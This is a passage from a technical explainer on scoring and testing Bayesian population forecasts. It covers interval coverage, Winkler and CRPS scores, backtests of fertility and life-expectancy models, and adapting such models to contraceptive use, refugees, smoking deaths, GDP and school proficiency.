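| B | 4.5 | 0.4 | 3.99 to 5.01 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.37 to 1.63 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.62 to 3.38 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
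| E | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.86 to 6.14 | 5.1 | 0.4 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the forecast median and the outcome, here $1.5/5=0.30$ children. It doesn't depend on the intervals.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Four of the five outcomes fall inside the 80% intervals, so coverage is 80%, as it should be. The intervals' average width is 0.77. Forecasters call a model calibrated if its 80% intervals contain about 80% of outcomes, and sharp if its intervals are narrow.

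The standardised error divides each absolute error by the forecast's standard deviation. Raftery and colleagues average these ratios and multiply by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25, so that a correct model scores 1 on average:

$$\text{standardised error} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{\hat\sigma_i}$$

The ratios are 0.50, 1.75, 1.00, 0.67 and 0.80. They average 0.94, so the standardised error is 1.18. The forecasts were slightly overconfident, although five countries are far too few to be sure.

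The Winkler interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1(y>u)$$

Lower scores are better. The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. For an 80% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval adds ten to the score. Country B's outcome is 0.19 above its interval, so its score is $1.03+1.87=2.90$. Every other country's score is the width of its interval. The average score is 1.14.

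Because of the factor of $2/\alpha$, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honest limits. Raising the upper limit by 0.01 always adds 0.01 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 0.10 whenever the outcome lies above the limit. If that happens 10% of the time, as it should, the expected reduction is also 0.01, so moving the limit doesn't improve the expected score.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole forecast distribution instead of one interval. With simulated trajectories, it is

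$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the outcome. Suppose there are only three trajectories, at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and the outcome is 2.1. Their average distance from the outcome is 0.167. The average distance between two draws, counting the cases in which both draws pick the same trajectory, is 0.178. The score is $0.167-0.089=0.078$. For a forecast with no spread, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it is in the same units and lower is better. For the five countries it averages 0.19, and country B accounts for half of the total.

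Another check is the probability integral transform, the share of trajectories that lie below each outcome. In the example the shares are 0.69, 0.96, 0.16, 0.75 and 0.21. Over many forecasts from a correct model, the shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are near 1, the forecasts are too low, and if they cluster near 0 and 1, the intervals are too narrow.

### Why one measure is not enough

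A forecaster can easily get good coverage with useless forecasts. If countries A, C, D and E were given an interval from 0 to 10 children and country B an interval containing only 0, coverage would be exactly 80%, but the average Winkler score would worsen from 1.14 to 18.4. A subtler way to inflate coverage is to make every interval wider than necessary. Doubling the widths in the table would raise coverage to 100% but worsen the Winkler score to 1.54.

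Two models can also have similar Winkler scores when one is much worse calibrated. Lunsford and West compared several simple models on series such as GDP growth, which tend to return to a stable average. At ten years ahead, 68% intervals based on the historical average had a median coverage of 50%, while those from a model that allowed each year to depend on the one before had 70%. The two models had almost the same Winkler scores because the better-calibrated intervals were typically about 40% longer.

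Measures of forecast performance sometimes seem to contradict each other. In *Bayesian probabilistic projections of proportions with limited data*, Comiskey, Cahill and colleagues (2025) modelled the share of contraceptives that the public sector supplies in 192 regions of 24 countries. They held out all surveys from after 2015 and tested five models on the 338 held-out figures. Their preferred model had the lowest typical error. Its 80% and 95% intervals contained 82% and 93% of the figures, but its standardised error was 3.46 when it should have been 1.

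The standardised error is the median ratio of error to standard deviation, multiplied by 1.48, so in half of the cases the error was at least 2.3 times the standard deviation. If normal 95% intervals used that standard deviation, they would have missed more than half of the figures, so the two measures must rest on different spreads. Perhaps the ratio leaves out the surveys' sampling error and the intervals include it. Anyone who finds such a conflict should resolve it before trusting either number.

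The models also ranked differently on different measures. The model with the narrowest 95% intervals, with a median width of 44 percentage points, had the lowest coverage. The model with the best standardised error had intervals 51 points wide. The preferred model's intervals were typically 47 points wide. Because a share can only lie between 0% and 100%, intervals that wide are not useful for planning, even if their coverage is good.

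### The fertility tests

Alkema and colleagues tested the original fertility model with two data cutoffs, 1980 and 1995. The typical errors below are the square roots of their mean squared errors, in children per woman.

| Cutoff | Period | Typical error | Below 80% interval | Above 80% interval | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1980–1985 | 0.33 | 11% | 11% | 94% |
| 1980 | 1985–1990 | 0.47 | 10% | 11% | 92% |
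| 1980 | 1990–1995 | 0.62 | 14% | 8% | 89% |
| 1980 | 1995–2000 | 0.77 | 21% | 7% | 87% |
| 1980 | 2000–2005 | 0.79 | 21% | 7% | 91% |
| 1980 | 2005–2010 | 0.77 | 15% | 7% | 94% |
| 1995 | 1995–2000 | 0.26 | 19% | 4% | 90% |
| 1995 | 2000–2005 | 0.41 | 19% | 6% | 93% |
| 1995 | 2005–2010 | 0.46 | 11% | 5% | 95% |

Thirty years after the 1980 forecast, 78% of countries were inside its 80% intervals, which is a good result over that long a period. The typical error stopped growing after about 20 years, which fits the tendency of late declines to make countries more alike again. From the mid-1990s on, however, the forecasts tended to be too high, with two to five times as many countries falling below the intervals as above them.

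But the test was easier than a real forecast. The figures up to 1980 came from the UN's 2008 edition, so the forecasts started from levels that already reflected almost 30 years of later surveys and corrections.

Liu and Raftery removed that advantage by letting past values differ between editions, and they compared the model with and without the measurement-error layer. Their 2018 preprint and the 2020 published version give different results for the same 402 forecasts.

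| Measure | Preprint, without layer | Preprint, with layer | Published, without layer | Published, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 80% intervals | 74.0% | 79.6% | 64.0% | 77.8% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 86.7% | 94.5% | 80.1% | 92.1% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.250 | 0.242 |

The published figures should replace those in the preprint. The layer looks less perfect in the published version but makes a much larger difference, raising the coverage of the 80% intervals by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 in the preprint. The mean error improves by only 3% in both versions, so the layer does little for the central forecast. Nearly all of its value comes from wider, better-calibrated intervals.

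The published version also splits the misses by direction. In 2005–2010, 20.9% of outcomes were above the 80% intervals and only 1.0% were below, or about 42 countries against 2. In 2010–2015 the figures were 17.8% and 4.7%. So the forecasts were too low, whereas those in the 1995 test were too high. If the errors were normally distributed, correctly centred intervals of the same width would have contained about 88% of the 2005–2010 outcomes. The actual coverage was 78%, close to the intended 80%, because the extra width of the intervals offset the low forecasts.

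Part of the reason is that the UN revised many estimates upwards, including Nigeria's. The model used the 2008 edition as its reference, so its estimates of the past inherited that edition's errors. An error layer can widen the intervals around a biased reference, but it can't correct the bias.

### The life expectancy test

Raftery and colleagues fitted their model to data for 1950–1995 and forecast male life expectancy in 158 countries for the next two five-year periods, 316 forecasts in all. For comparison, a UN analyst made forecasts with the older UN method, choosing one of its five preset curves for each country based on the country's trend over the previous two decades. The new model's mean absolute error was 1.07 years, 42% lower than the older method's 1.86. The analyst worked after the outcomes were known, which could only have helped the older method.

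| Interval | Share of outcomes inside | Average half-width in years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.0% | 1.66 |
| 90% | 89.2% | 2.13 |
| 95% | 92.1% | 2.54 |

The standardised error was 1.04. The 80% intervals had a half-width of 1.66 years, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 years. Normally distributed errors with that spread would have a mean absolute error of 1.04 years, close to the actual 1.07. The 95% intervals were slightly too narrow, as one would expect if a few countries had mortality crises.

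Besides excluding the HIV countries, the test covers only ten years and treats the UN's 2008 estimates as the truth both before and after the cutoff. For countries with poor death records, those estimates come largely from model life tables and may be smoother than real life expectancy.

### How many tests there really are

If the 402 fertility forecasts were independent, a model with true coverage of 80% would have measured coverage within about 4 percentage points of 80% in 95% of tests. They are not independent, for several reasons.

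Forecasts for one country from one cutoff share most of their errors. In a random walk, the error after ten years is the error after nine years plus one more shock, so the two have a correlation of $\sqrt{9/10}=0.95$. Liu and colleagues found that about 0.7 of each year's shock carries over to the next, which makes the correlation even higher. Scoring all ten years separately therefore gives little more information than scoring one.

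The lopsided results for 2005–2010 suggest that forecast misses are also correlated across countries. If the misses in any two countries have correlation $r$, the earlier formula for the average of correlated shocks gives the variance of the measured coverage, with $p(1-p)$ in place of $\sigma^2$, where $p$ is the true coverage. With 201 countries and $r=0$, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. With $r=0.05$, it is 9.4 points, the same as for 18 independent countries. A measured coverage of 70% would then be compatible with a perfectly calibrated model.

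Comparisons between two models are more reliable than this suggests, because both models face the same outcomes and much of the shared luck cancels out. The 14-point gain from the error layer is therefore better established than the exact figure of 77.8%. To estimate the uncertainty of a comparison, the forecaster can repeatedly resample whole countries, with all their periods, and recalculate the difference between the models each time. This accounts for errors shared within a country, but only adding cutoffs, spaced far enough apart, helps with errors shared between countries.

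### Groups that fail inside a good average

Suppose 80 countries have complete birth registers and 120 rely on surveys. If the 80% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in the first group and 70% in the second, the pooled coverage is exactly 80%, even though the intervals are too wide where the data are good and too narrow where they are poor.

In the B-spline comparison described earlier, most of the African observations that fell outside bayesTFR's intervals were above them. The comparison with a neural network found too many observations below the intervals in countries with a TFR between 1.5 and 2.1. The life expectancy intervals had an average half-width of 2.2 years in Africa and 1.3 in North America, so a pooled coverage figure combines intervals of very different widths.

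The forecaster should at least split the results by region, data quality, forecast horizon and the level of the indicator at the cutoff, and should count misses above and below the intervals separately. The forecaster should choose these groups before looking at the results. The groups soon become small, and with ten independent countries, even a perfectly calibrated model has a 12% chance that six or fewer outcomes fall inside its 80% intervals. If the model does poorly for one small group, the forecaster should check whether it also does poorly for that group at other cutoffs.

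### Horizons longer than the data

The UN publishes forecasts to 2100, but most national series start in 1950, so they are too short to test forecasts that far ahead. Training a model on the first 45 years leaves enough data for one 25-year test but not for a 50-year test.

Tests on longer economic series give some idea of what to expect. Lunsford and West used 136 yearly series for ten indicators, including GDP growth, inflation, population growth and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. Most began in the 1870s. They trained six simple models on at least 48 years of data, forecast the average of each indicator over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, and repeated this from every later year. They used 68% intervals because testing 95% intervals requires many more outcomes.

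They divided the series into stationary ones, which return to a stable average, and non-stationary ones, such as interest rates, which do not. The table shows results for two of the models, a random walk and an autoregressive model of the kind bayesTFR uses for fertility after the decline. The range covers the middle half of the series.

| Model and type of series | Years ahead | Median coverage of 68% intervals | Range |
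|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, non-stationary | 10 | 70% | 58% to 77% |
| Random walk, non-stationary | 25 | 72% | 39% to 84% |
| Random walk, non-stationary | 50 | 78% | 44% to 89% |
| Autoregressive, stationary | 10 | 70% | 61% to 80% |
| Autoregressive, stationary | 25 | 66% | 53% to 78% |
| Autoregressive, stationary | 50 | 54% | 28% to 80% |

They conclude that the random walk is reasonably well calibrated for non-stationary series at 10 and 25 years, and the autoregressive model for stationary ones. At 50 years they find no well-calibrated model for either type. The choice of model matters a lot. On the non-stationary series, the autoregressive model's median coverage at 25 years was only 40%. On the stationary ones, the random walk's 68% intervals contained 98% of outcomes, because they were typically more than 14 times as long as the intervals based on the historical average.

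The 50-year result partly reflects a lack of evidence. A series with 53 overlapping 50-year forecasts contains only about two that don't overlap. With two independent tests, even a perfect model's measured coverage would have a standard error of about 33 points, and coverage for the middle half of the series would range from roughly 46% to 90%. For the random walk, that range was 44% to 89%. But the probability integral transforms were also uneven at 50 years, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

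It is unclear how far these results apply to demography, because the series come mostly from rich countries and the models have no drift curve or pooling. Fertility and life expectancy follow a more regular path than interest rates, which should make them easier to forecast. But a drift curve adds a source of error that grows with time and that a random walk without drift doesn't have.

For life expectancy, forecasters could run longer tests, of 50 years, in the few countries with long, good records, where the forecasts are easiest. Some series in the Human Mortality Database run for up to 274 years, according to Clark. Everywhere else, a forecast for 2100 depends on assumptions that held-out data can't check.

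### Widening intervals that are too narrow

When a test shows that intervals are too narrow, the simplest repair is to widen them all by a constant factor. Clark did this with the mortality forecasts from the six cutoffs. To find the factor, Clark divided each forecast error by the standard deviation the model had given it. If the model had been right, these ratios would have had a standard deviation of 1. Their actual standard deviation was 1.57, which Clark used as the correction factor.

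| Interval | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| 95% | 86.9% | 93.7% |

The factor nearly repaired the 95% intervals but made the 80% intervals too wide. It moved the 80% limits from 1.28 to 2.01 standard deviations from the centre, and the 95% limits from 1.96 to 3.08.

| Distance from the centre, in the model's standard deviations | Outcomes within it | Expected for a normal distribution |
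|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 75.7% | 80.0% |
| 1.96 | 86.9% | 95.0% |
| 2.01 | 87.3% | 95.6% |
| 3.08 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Most errors were close to the size the model predicted, but a few were far larger, which inflates the standard deviation and therefore the factor. Interpolating in the table gives a factor of about 1.2 for an 80% interval and slightly more than 1.57 for a 95% interval. Estimating a separate factor for each interval, from the share of errors it should contain, avoids this problem. A forecast distribution with heavier tails would also help.

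A second problem is that the factor came from the same errors it then corrected, so the improved coverage is partly guaranteed. A fairer test would be to calculate the factor from errors at the cutoffs up to 2000 and apply it to the forecasts from 2010. Errors from 2010 were less than half as large as those from 1980, so an old factor might well be too large for recent forecasts.

Widening the intervals also treats every error as random. The forecasts from 1980 were on average 1.88 years too high, and their mean absolute error was 1.94 years, so nearly all of the error was in the same direction. Wider intervals would contain more of the outcomes, but the forecasts would still be too high. The forecaster should look for the cause of such a bias before applying a multiplier.

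A widening factor estimated from short forecasts also does not carry over to long ones. In the earlier example, the yearly shock is 0.06, the drift's uncertainty is 0.02, and the present level is known exactly. If the model wrongly puts the drift's uncertainty at 0.01, its intervals should be 1.29 times as wide ten years ahead and 1.66 times as wide fifty years ahead. Widening every interval by 1.29 would correct the ones the forecaster can test but leave the later ones too narrow. Correcting the estimate of the drift's uncertainty works better for the later intervals because that correction grows with the horizon.

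## Adapting the model to other indicators

Fertility and life expectancy suit this kind of model unusually well because their speed of change depends on their level, many countries have already gone through most of the change, and the UN publishes a long series for each country. Few other indicators have all three advantages, so a forecaster should check for them before fitting the model to a new indicator.

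### Questions to ask first

The plot of countries' steps against their levels, described earlier, usually shows whether the speed of change depends on the level. If the steps form a hump, a drift curve will help. If they scatter around the same average at every level, a constant drift does as well with fewer parameters. Indicators that rise and later fall need more care because they pass each level twice, in opposite directions.

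Estimating the ceiling of a rising indicator requires data from enough countries that have nearly reached it. If none has, pooling can't help, and the prior determines the ceiling. A quick check is to refit the model without the most advanced countries and see how far the forecasts for the others move.

If an indicator has natural limits, as a share does, modelling it on the logit scale keeps every trajectory within them. A logit step of 0.2 is worth about 5 percentage points at a share of 50% but only 0.4 points at 2%, so shocks shrink near the limits. For a quantity that grows by percentages, a log scale keeps trajectories above zero and shrinks shocks near it. Neither scale can represent an exact zero.

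A forecaster adapting the model to another indicator should check where the measurement error comes from and whether anyone publishes its size. Survey programmes publish sampling errors, which set a minimum for the measurement error, and several sources for the same year help to estimate the rest. If there is only one official series with no stated error, the forecaster should at least refit the model with a few plausible error sizes.

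The answers differ a lot between the five indicators in this section.

| Indicator | Scale | Expected change | Information about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive use | Probit | B-spline curve that depends on the level | Published sampling errors, several survey programmes |
| Refugees as a share of population | Untransformed | Logistic curve that reverses at a peak | None, so the counts pass as exact |
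| Share of deaths due to smoking | Untransformed | Double logistic curve over time | Scatter in each country's series |
| GDP per head | Log | No clear link to the level | Disagreement between sources |
| School proficiency | Logit | Trend over time | Scatter around the trend |

### Contraceptive use

The Family Planning Estimation Tool produces yearly estimates and short forecasts of contraceptive use. Monitoring officers who work in or with health ministries in 34 countries use it for their national figures. In their 2025 paper on the tool, Alkema and colleagues model two quantities and calculate the rest from them. One is demand, the share of women who use contraception or have an unmet need for it. The other is the share of that demand that modern methods satisfy. Modern use is the product of the two, as in this invented country:

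| Stage | Demand | Share satisfied | Modern use | Unmet need for modern methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 30% | 9% | 21% |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Late | 80% | 80% | 64% | 16% |

Unmet need rises and then falls, although both modelled quantities only rise. A drift curve for unmet need itself would fail because a country at 20% could be moving in either direction.

Both quantities move on the probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range much as the logit does. A B-spline curve like the one described earlier gives the expected step, and part of each departure from that step carries over into the next year. For married women, the ceilings can range from 10% to 100%. The team first fits the long-term trends without departures, then holds the regional averages fixed while it estimates the departures and the survey errors, so that short-term movements don't distort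 the long-term curve.

Besides surveys, the tool can use clinic records, such as the number of contraceptives handed out. These records often miss some methods. Suppose 30% of women use modern methods but the records omit sterilization, which accounts for 8 points, so they show 22%. If they show 24% a year later and sterilization hasn't changed, the rise of 2 points is still correct. The model therefore uses only the yearly changes in the records. It gives them more weight in countries where earlier changes matched the surveys. Alkema and colleagues report that the records improve forecasts for years after the last survey, especially where growth has stalled or sped up.

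Data on unmarried women are much scarcer. Kantorová, Wheldon and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating progress towards meeting women's contraceptive needs in 185 countries*, had figures on unmarried women's unmet need from only 72 countries or areas. They grouped countries by geography and by whether at least 2% of unmarried women had recently had sex. For 71 countries in Asia and northern Africa, they inferred the sexual-activity group from the share of religious people in the population. The grouping matters for a country without data because its estimate comes entirely from other countries. But moving Indonesia, which has many surveys, to the other group made no meaningful difference.

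To test the tool, Alkema and colleagues removed all surveys from 2020 onwards and compared the forecasts for 2024 with estimates based on all the data. For married women, the median absolute error in modern use was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for the previous version. But in a country with no new survey, this mostly compares the model with itself. Their comparison with new DHS surveys in sub-Saharan Africa, where the error fell only from 2.5 to 2.1 points, is a better test.

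The forecasts were also too high, by a median of 1.7 points compared with those surveys, probably because the curve allows only growth when the indicator is below the ceiling.

### Refugee populations

Refugee numbers can multiply within a year when a war starts, and fall when it ends. *Bayesian Projection of Refugee and Asylum Seeker Populations* (Susmann and Raftery, 2024) models refugees and asylum seekers from each country as a share of that country's population, including those abroad. The UN needed such forecasts as an input to its migration projections.

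An algorithm first splits each country's history into crises by finding the peaks and the low points between them. Within a crisis, the share follows a logistic curve whose pace is positive before the peak and negative after it. If the upper limit is 8%, a country at 4% gains 0.6 percentage points a year at a pace of 0.3 and loses the same amount at a pace of −0.3. The model pools the paces across crises using a long-tailed Student's t-distribution, which pulls unusually fast crises towards the average less than a normal distribution would.

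If a crisis is still growing, its peak date is unknown, so the program simulates paths that peak between 0 and 15 years ahead and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on how long past crises grew and how high they peaked. The model assumes an exponential distribution for the length of the growth phase, so the expected time to the peak doesn't shorten as a crisis gets older. Only the level it has reached can make an early peak more likely.

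The model has no measurement-error layer, so it takes the UN refugee agency's counts as exact, and its random term covers both real shocks and counting errors. If officials register a backlog of refugees in one year, the model treats the whole jump as real and starts its forecast from the higher level.

Because the model uses an untransformed scale, simulated shares can also fall below zero. The program resets these to 0.001, or 0.1% of the population, which is four times the 0.025% at which the researchers consider a crisis over. A log scale would avoid the negative values.

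The benchmark in the tests was the UN's rule of thumb that two-thirds of refugees return within five years. Errors are in percentage points of population.

| Forecast | Countries | Error, model | Error, benchmark | Inside 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, average of five cutoffs | 25 to 29 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 94% |
| 5 years, from 2011 | 16 | 1.46 | 1.58 | 75% |
| 5 years, from 2016 | 22 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 77% or 82% |
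| 10 years, from 2011 | 13 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 77% |

(The paper's text and its table give different coverage for the forecasts from 2016, a difference of one country.)

The model was clearly better than the benchmark one year ahead and about level with it after that. Its main advantage over longer periods is that it provides intervals, though with 13 to 22 countries their coverage is only roughly known.

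The benchmark also forecasts a smaller decline than the rule it represents. It assumes that the latest figure is halfway down a logistic decline from a peak twice as high, and that two-thirds of the peak number will be back home after five years. This leaves two-thirds of the current refugees abroad, whereas the rule would leave one-third. Since most of the errors seem to have come from forecasting too few refugees, a benchmark with the rule's larger decline would probably have done worse.

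Susmann and Raftery excluded countries from their tests if a crisis began there after the cutoff, and their model never forecasts a new one. Their data end in 2021 and don't include Ukraine, which millions fled after Russia invaded in 2022. The model suits the 35 countries that already had a crisis under way, but adding up its forecasts would give a world total that is too low.

### Deaths due to smoking

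Smoking-related deaths rise and fall once, decades after smoking itself does. Li and Raftery (2019), in *Estimating and Forecasting the Smoking-Attributable Mortality Fraction for Both Genders Jointly*, forecast the share of all deaths that smoking causes in more than 60 countries. Their drift depends on the calendar year and not on the level:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + G(t+1) - G(t) + \varepsilon_t$$

$G$ is a double logistic curve over time, an S-curve for the rise minus a later one for the fall. Suppose both have a height of 30% and a steepness of 0.1 per year, with midpoints in 1965 and 2010. The share is then 14.7% in both years, but it is rising by about 0.7 percentage points a year in 1965 and falling just as fast in 2010.

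With a time-based drift, a shock that puts a country 2 points below its curve keeps it 2 points below on average, even as the curve approaches zero, so some trajectories become negative. Li and Raftery set negative values to zero. The forecast for American men in 2050 has a median of 4.3% and a 95% interval of 0.0% to 8.3%.

Women usually started smoking later than men, and by 2015 both sexes had passed their peak in only 19 countries. The model therefore links the timing of each country's female curve to its male curve and uses one world distribution for the time between the rise and the fall in both sexes. A lot of uncertainty remains. The 95% interval for Dutch women in 2050 is wide, at 0.0% to 19.3%, because their share was only just levelling off. The interval for Dutch men, who were long past their peak, is 1.4% to 9.7%.

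The error layer gives each country one standard deviation, which Li and Raftery estimate from the data and pool across countries. This standard deviation is tiny for the United States and larger for Hong Kong and Chile. But it covers only random scatter, and the indicator is also an estimate. It is calculated by inferring past smoking from lung cancer deaths, using risks from an American study that began in 1982. For most other diseases, the calculation halves the extra risk from smoking to allow for other causes. An error in these assumptions would shift the whole series. Li and Raftery left out China and India, partly because lung cancer there has important causes besides smoking.

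They compared the forecasts with simply repeating the last observed value. Errors are averages over the whole test period, in percentage points.

| Test period | Sex | Error, model | Error, last value | Inside 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | Men | 0.7 | 1.0 | 78% |
| 2005–2015 | Men | 1.1 | 1.4 | 72% |
| 2000–2015 | Men | 1.6 | 1.7 | 65% |
| 2010–2015 | Women | 0.7 | 0.9 | 83% |
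| 2005–2015 | Women | 1.0 | 1.2 | 80% |
| 2000–2015 | Women | 1.1 | 1.5 | 81% |

The averages don't show how results differed between groups. For men in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the last value was a better forecast than the model in all three periods. In the longest period, its error was 1.7 points and the model's was 1.9. The test included only countries whose male series fit a double logistic curve reasonably well, and this filter used data up to 2015, including the test years. The curve would probably do worse in the excluded countries.

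Pooling helped the point forecasts more than the intervals. Without the world distribution, the error for men over 2000–2015 rose to 1.8 points, but the 80% intervals were about 50% wider, so they contained 84% of outcomes instead of 65%.

### GDP per head

GDP per head has no known ceiling, and on a log scale 2% annual growth is a step of about 0.02 at any level. If poor countries reliably grew faster than rich ones, which economists call convergence, the drift would depend on the level. The evidence for this is weak. In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) studied 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 using a latent factor model, in which a few unobserved series account for the movements countries share. Rates of convergence differed widely, and some were so slow that the countries might not converge within a century.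 A country that closes 0.2% of the gap each year still has 82% of it left after 100 years, so its drift is almost impossible to distinguish from a constant one.

Errors in the official figures can also create convergence that doesn't exist. Suppose all countries grow at the same rate, their log GDP per head has a standard deviation of 1 across countries, and each figure has an independent error of 0.3, or roughly 30%. A country whose starting figure is too low will then seem to grow faster. Regressing growth on the starting figure gives a slope of

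$$-\frac{0.3^2}{1+0.3^2} = -0.083,$$

so over ten years poor countries would seem to close 8% of the gap. Errors of this size are realistic. When Nigeria updated the base year of its national accounts in 2014, its estimated GDP for 2013 rose by 89%.

*Latent Estimation of GDP, GDP per capita, and Population* (2017) describes an error layer for such data. The model estimates true GDP and true population from several historical and modern sources and defines true GDP per head as their ratio, so a better population figure also improves the estimate of GDP per head. It has one error size for each type of figure. Because poor countries' accounts are in doubt, the error sizes should also vary by country, with pooling, as in the smoking model.

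Long forecasts are very uncertain even with a simple model. Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the drift has a standard error of 0.005, both on the log scale. After 100 years the standard deviation is $\sqrt{100\times0.04^2+100^2\times0.005^2}=0.64$, and the 80% interval runs from 0.44 to 2.3 times the median. Müller and colleagues found that pooling gave narrower intervals than forecasting each country from its own history, but that the 100-year paths remained very uncertain. It is hard to establish whether the narrower intervals are well calibrated, because 118 years of data don't contain two separate 100-year periods.

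### School proficiency and the effect of a shock

*On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress* (Kaplan, Jude and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the share of 15-year-olds who reach minimum proficiency in reading and mathematics from the results of 53 countries and economies in the five rounds of the OECD's PISA tests between 2009 and 2022. The model uses growth curves instead of a random walk. Each country has a starting level and a rate of change on the logit scale, and each round's result scatters independently around that trend.

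The model predicts each country's rate from changes in about 30 national indicators, such as school enrolment and women's employment. Because there are so many candidate predictors, it averages over many regressions, weighting each by its posterior probability. No single regression had a probability above 4%. The projections put about 65% of students at or above the minimum in 2033, with little change on average but large falls in some groups. Among German girls, for example, the share proficient in reading is projected to fall from 87% in 2009 to 67%.

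Model averaging accounts for uncertainty about which indicators to include, but every regression in the average assumes that the growth rate of 2009–2022 continues. Kaplan and colleagues use only past changes in the indicators. They therefore don't have to forecast the indicators, but a future change in enrolment would not affect the projections.

The approaches differ most in what they assume about shocks. The table shows what happens after an indicator falls 5 points below its expected path. It uses an illustrative carry-over of 70% per step and ignores any drift that depends on the level.

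| Assumption | One step later | Five steps later | Ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scatter around a trend (school proficiency) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Departure from a trend that fades (contraceptive model of 2020) | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Random walk (refugees, smoking) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Random walk with carry-over (Family Planning Estimation Tool) | 8.5 | 14.7 | 16.3 |

In a growth curve, a bad round is temporary and future shocks don't accumulate as they do in a random walk. The intervals widen only because the rate of change is uncertain. Scores in some countries dropped steeply in 2022, after the COVID-19 school closures, and the right forecast depends on whether those losses last. Kaplan and colleagues tried three versions of the curve: a straight line, one with a separate 2022 level, and one in which the trend bent before the pandemic. The three versions had almost the same predictive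 scores.

Those scores came from leaving out one observation at a time, which tests how well a model fills gaps. The researchers didn't hold out a later round. Refitting the model to the rounds up to 2018 and forecasting 2022 would be a better test, and the 2025 round provides another.

### When a plain random walk is enough

A random walk with constant drift is enough if the curve doesn't bend within the forecast period. In the fertility table for the invented country, extending the latest five-year fall for ten years from a TFR of 4.10 gives 2.30, close to the curve's 2.18. Doing the same from 3.11, just before the decline slows, gives 1.13, while the curve gives 1.73.

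Even a constant drift is hard to estimate from a short series. With 15 yearly steps and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.06, the drift's standard error is 0.015 a year, which adds up to 0.39 after 25 years. Partial pooling helps here too, and there is only one drift parameter per country instead of five. If the pooled drift is still small compared with its uncertainty, the forecaster can set it to zero.

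A transition curve isn't justified when countries don't follow a common path. The Family Planning Estimation Tool leaves it out for one quantity, the share of women with an unmet need for modern methods who use a traditional one, and models that share as a random walk without drift on the probit scale. The curve is also hard to justify when single events such as wars cause most of the change, or when it predicts held-out data no better than the last observed value does, as with smoking deaths among men outside the OECD.

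Some indicators, such as yearly GDP growth, tend to return to the same average. Even a random walk without drift is wrong for these, and its forecast intervals were far too wide in Lunsford and West's tests. An autoregressive process like the one in bayesTFR's post-transition model fits them better.
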